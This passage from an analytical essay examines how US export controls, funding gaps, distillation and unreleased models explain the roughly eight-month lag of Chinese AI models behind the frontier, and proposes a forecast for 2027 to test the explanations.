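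Neither company gave the delay in months, and both were forecasting, because the rule's grace period hadn't ended. Their statements are evidence that Chinese companies expect to be short of compute for training, but we can't tell from them how large they expect the shortage to be.

Start-ups may suffer more than large companies. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable because they would have to rent computing capacity from their rivals. Moonshot made the best open-weight model of late 2026, so a rule that barely changes China's total computing capacity could still slow the Chinese laboratory closest to the frontier.

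### Other explanations for the gap

A gap of eight months could come from a difference in funding rather than from chips. According to the summary on Caixin's page, US private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's. That figure may leave out much of what large companies pay for from their own profits, and Beijing adds public money, but a difference that large would leave Chinese laboratories with less compute even if Nvidia could sell to them freely. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, similarly argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because AI revenue attracts further investment.

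Raschka's data allow a rough test of this. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford, which is a great many. Ergo may have been a low priority, and one model is weak evidence. But the comparison shows that a developer can trail by six months for reasons unrelated to export controls.

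A shortage of talent is a weaker explanation. China wrote 41 percent of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, according to the same summary of Stanford's report, so such a shortage would be surprising. However, citations don't measure experience running very large training jobs, which few people anywhere have.

Distillation has the opposite effect, making the gap look smaller than the difference in compute would suggest. According to scaling01, Anthropic has traced distillation attempts on its models to Chinese laboratories several times, and measured progress has been faster in China than in the United States since about autumn 2025. Distillation would make scores rise quickly, but so would tuning to benchmarks or the general advantage of following someone else.

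Comparing only released models also understates the gap, because American companies have stronger models they haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about three and a half months before the public got Fable 5, a model of similar strength. Adding that delay to Raschka's three months would give a gap of more than six. The true addition may be smaller, because the February version may have been weaker and Chinese laboratories hold models back too. But scaling01 thinks that American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add another month.

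### What a match can prove

A model released in mid-2026 was trained mostly on chips that were running around the end of 2025, when everyone else had about 6 times as much compute as Chinese developers. With that ratio, the formula gives a backward-looking lag of 8.3 months, compared with the 8 months CAISI measured.

The match proves very little, because that calculation assumed that Chinese developers learn new methods immediately and gain nothing from distillation. If they instead wait six months for new methods and distillation cuts the compute they need by a factor of 2.5, the lag is 8.2 months, which fits CAISI's result just as well. With a factor of 6, the lag is 4.2 months, which fits Epoch AI's figure for early 2026. Nobody knows the right factor, so an analyst who chooses it after seeing the gap can match almost any measurement.

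These explanations also imply different effects of the controls. If China had half as much compute as everyone else and waited seven months for new methods, it would also trail by about eight months. But the controls could have caused at most three of those months, because equal compute would have removed only three. If China had a tenth of the compute, the controls could account for the whole gap. The measured gap is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence on compute, prices and counterfactual demand.

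Several errors are easy to make in such an estimate:

- Leaving out algorithms. With the 2026 inputs, a lag based on hardware alone is 33 months, three times the full estimate and far longer than any gap on record.
- Choosing the measured gap that suits the argument. In 2026 alone, published figures ran from near parity to ten months.
- Quoting the result without a range. If every input in the sensitivity table except the smuggling count takes its most favourable value for China, the lag is under one month. If they all take the least favourable value, it is 28 months. Both extremes are very unlikely, since the errors would all have to point the same way, but a single figure such as 10.5 hides how little the inputs settle.

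A better test is to predict how the gap will change. China had about a sixth as much compute as everyone else at the end of 2025 and about a tenth as much at the end of 2026, which should add about two months to the lag of Chinese models trained in 2027. If CAISI's measure of the gap was 8 months in 2026, it should be around 10 by the end of 2027, and closer to 11 if regulators close remote access completely. If the gap on private tests stays at 8 months or shrinks, Chinese developers will have made up for the lost compute in some other way, probably through distillation or faster copying of methods. If it grows much beyond 11 months, the compute shortage is probably slowing their research as well as their training runs.
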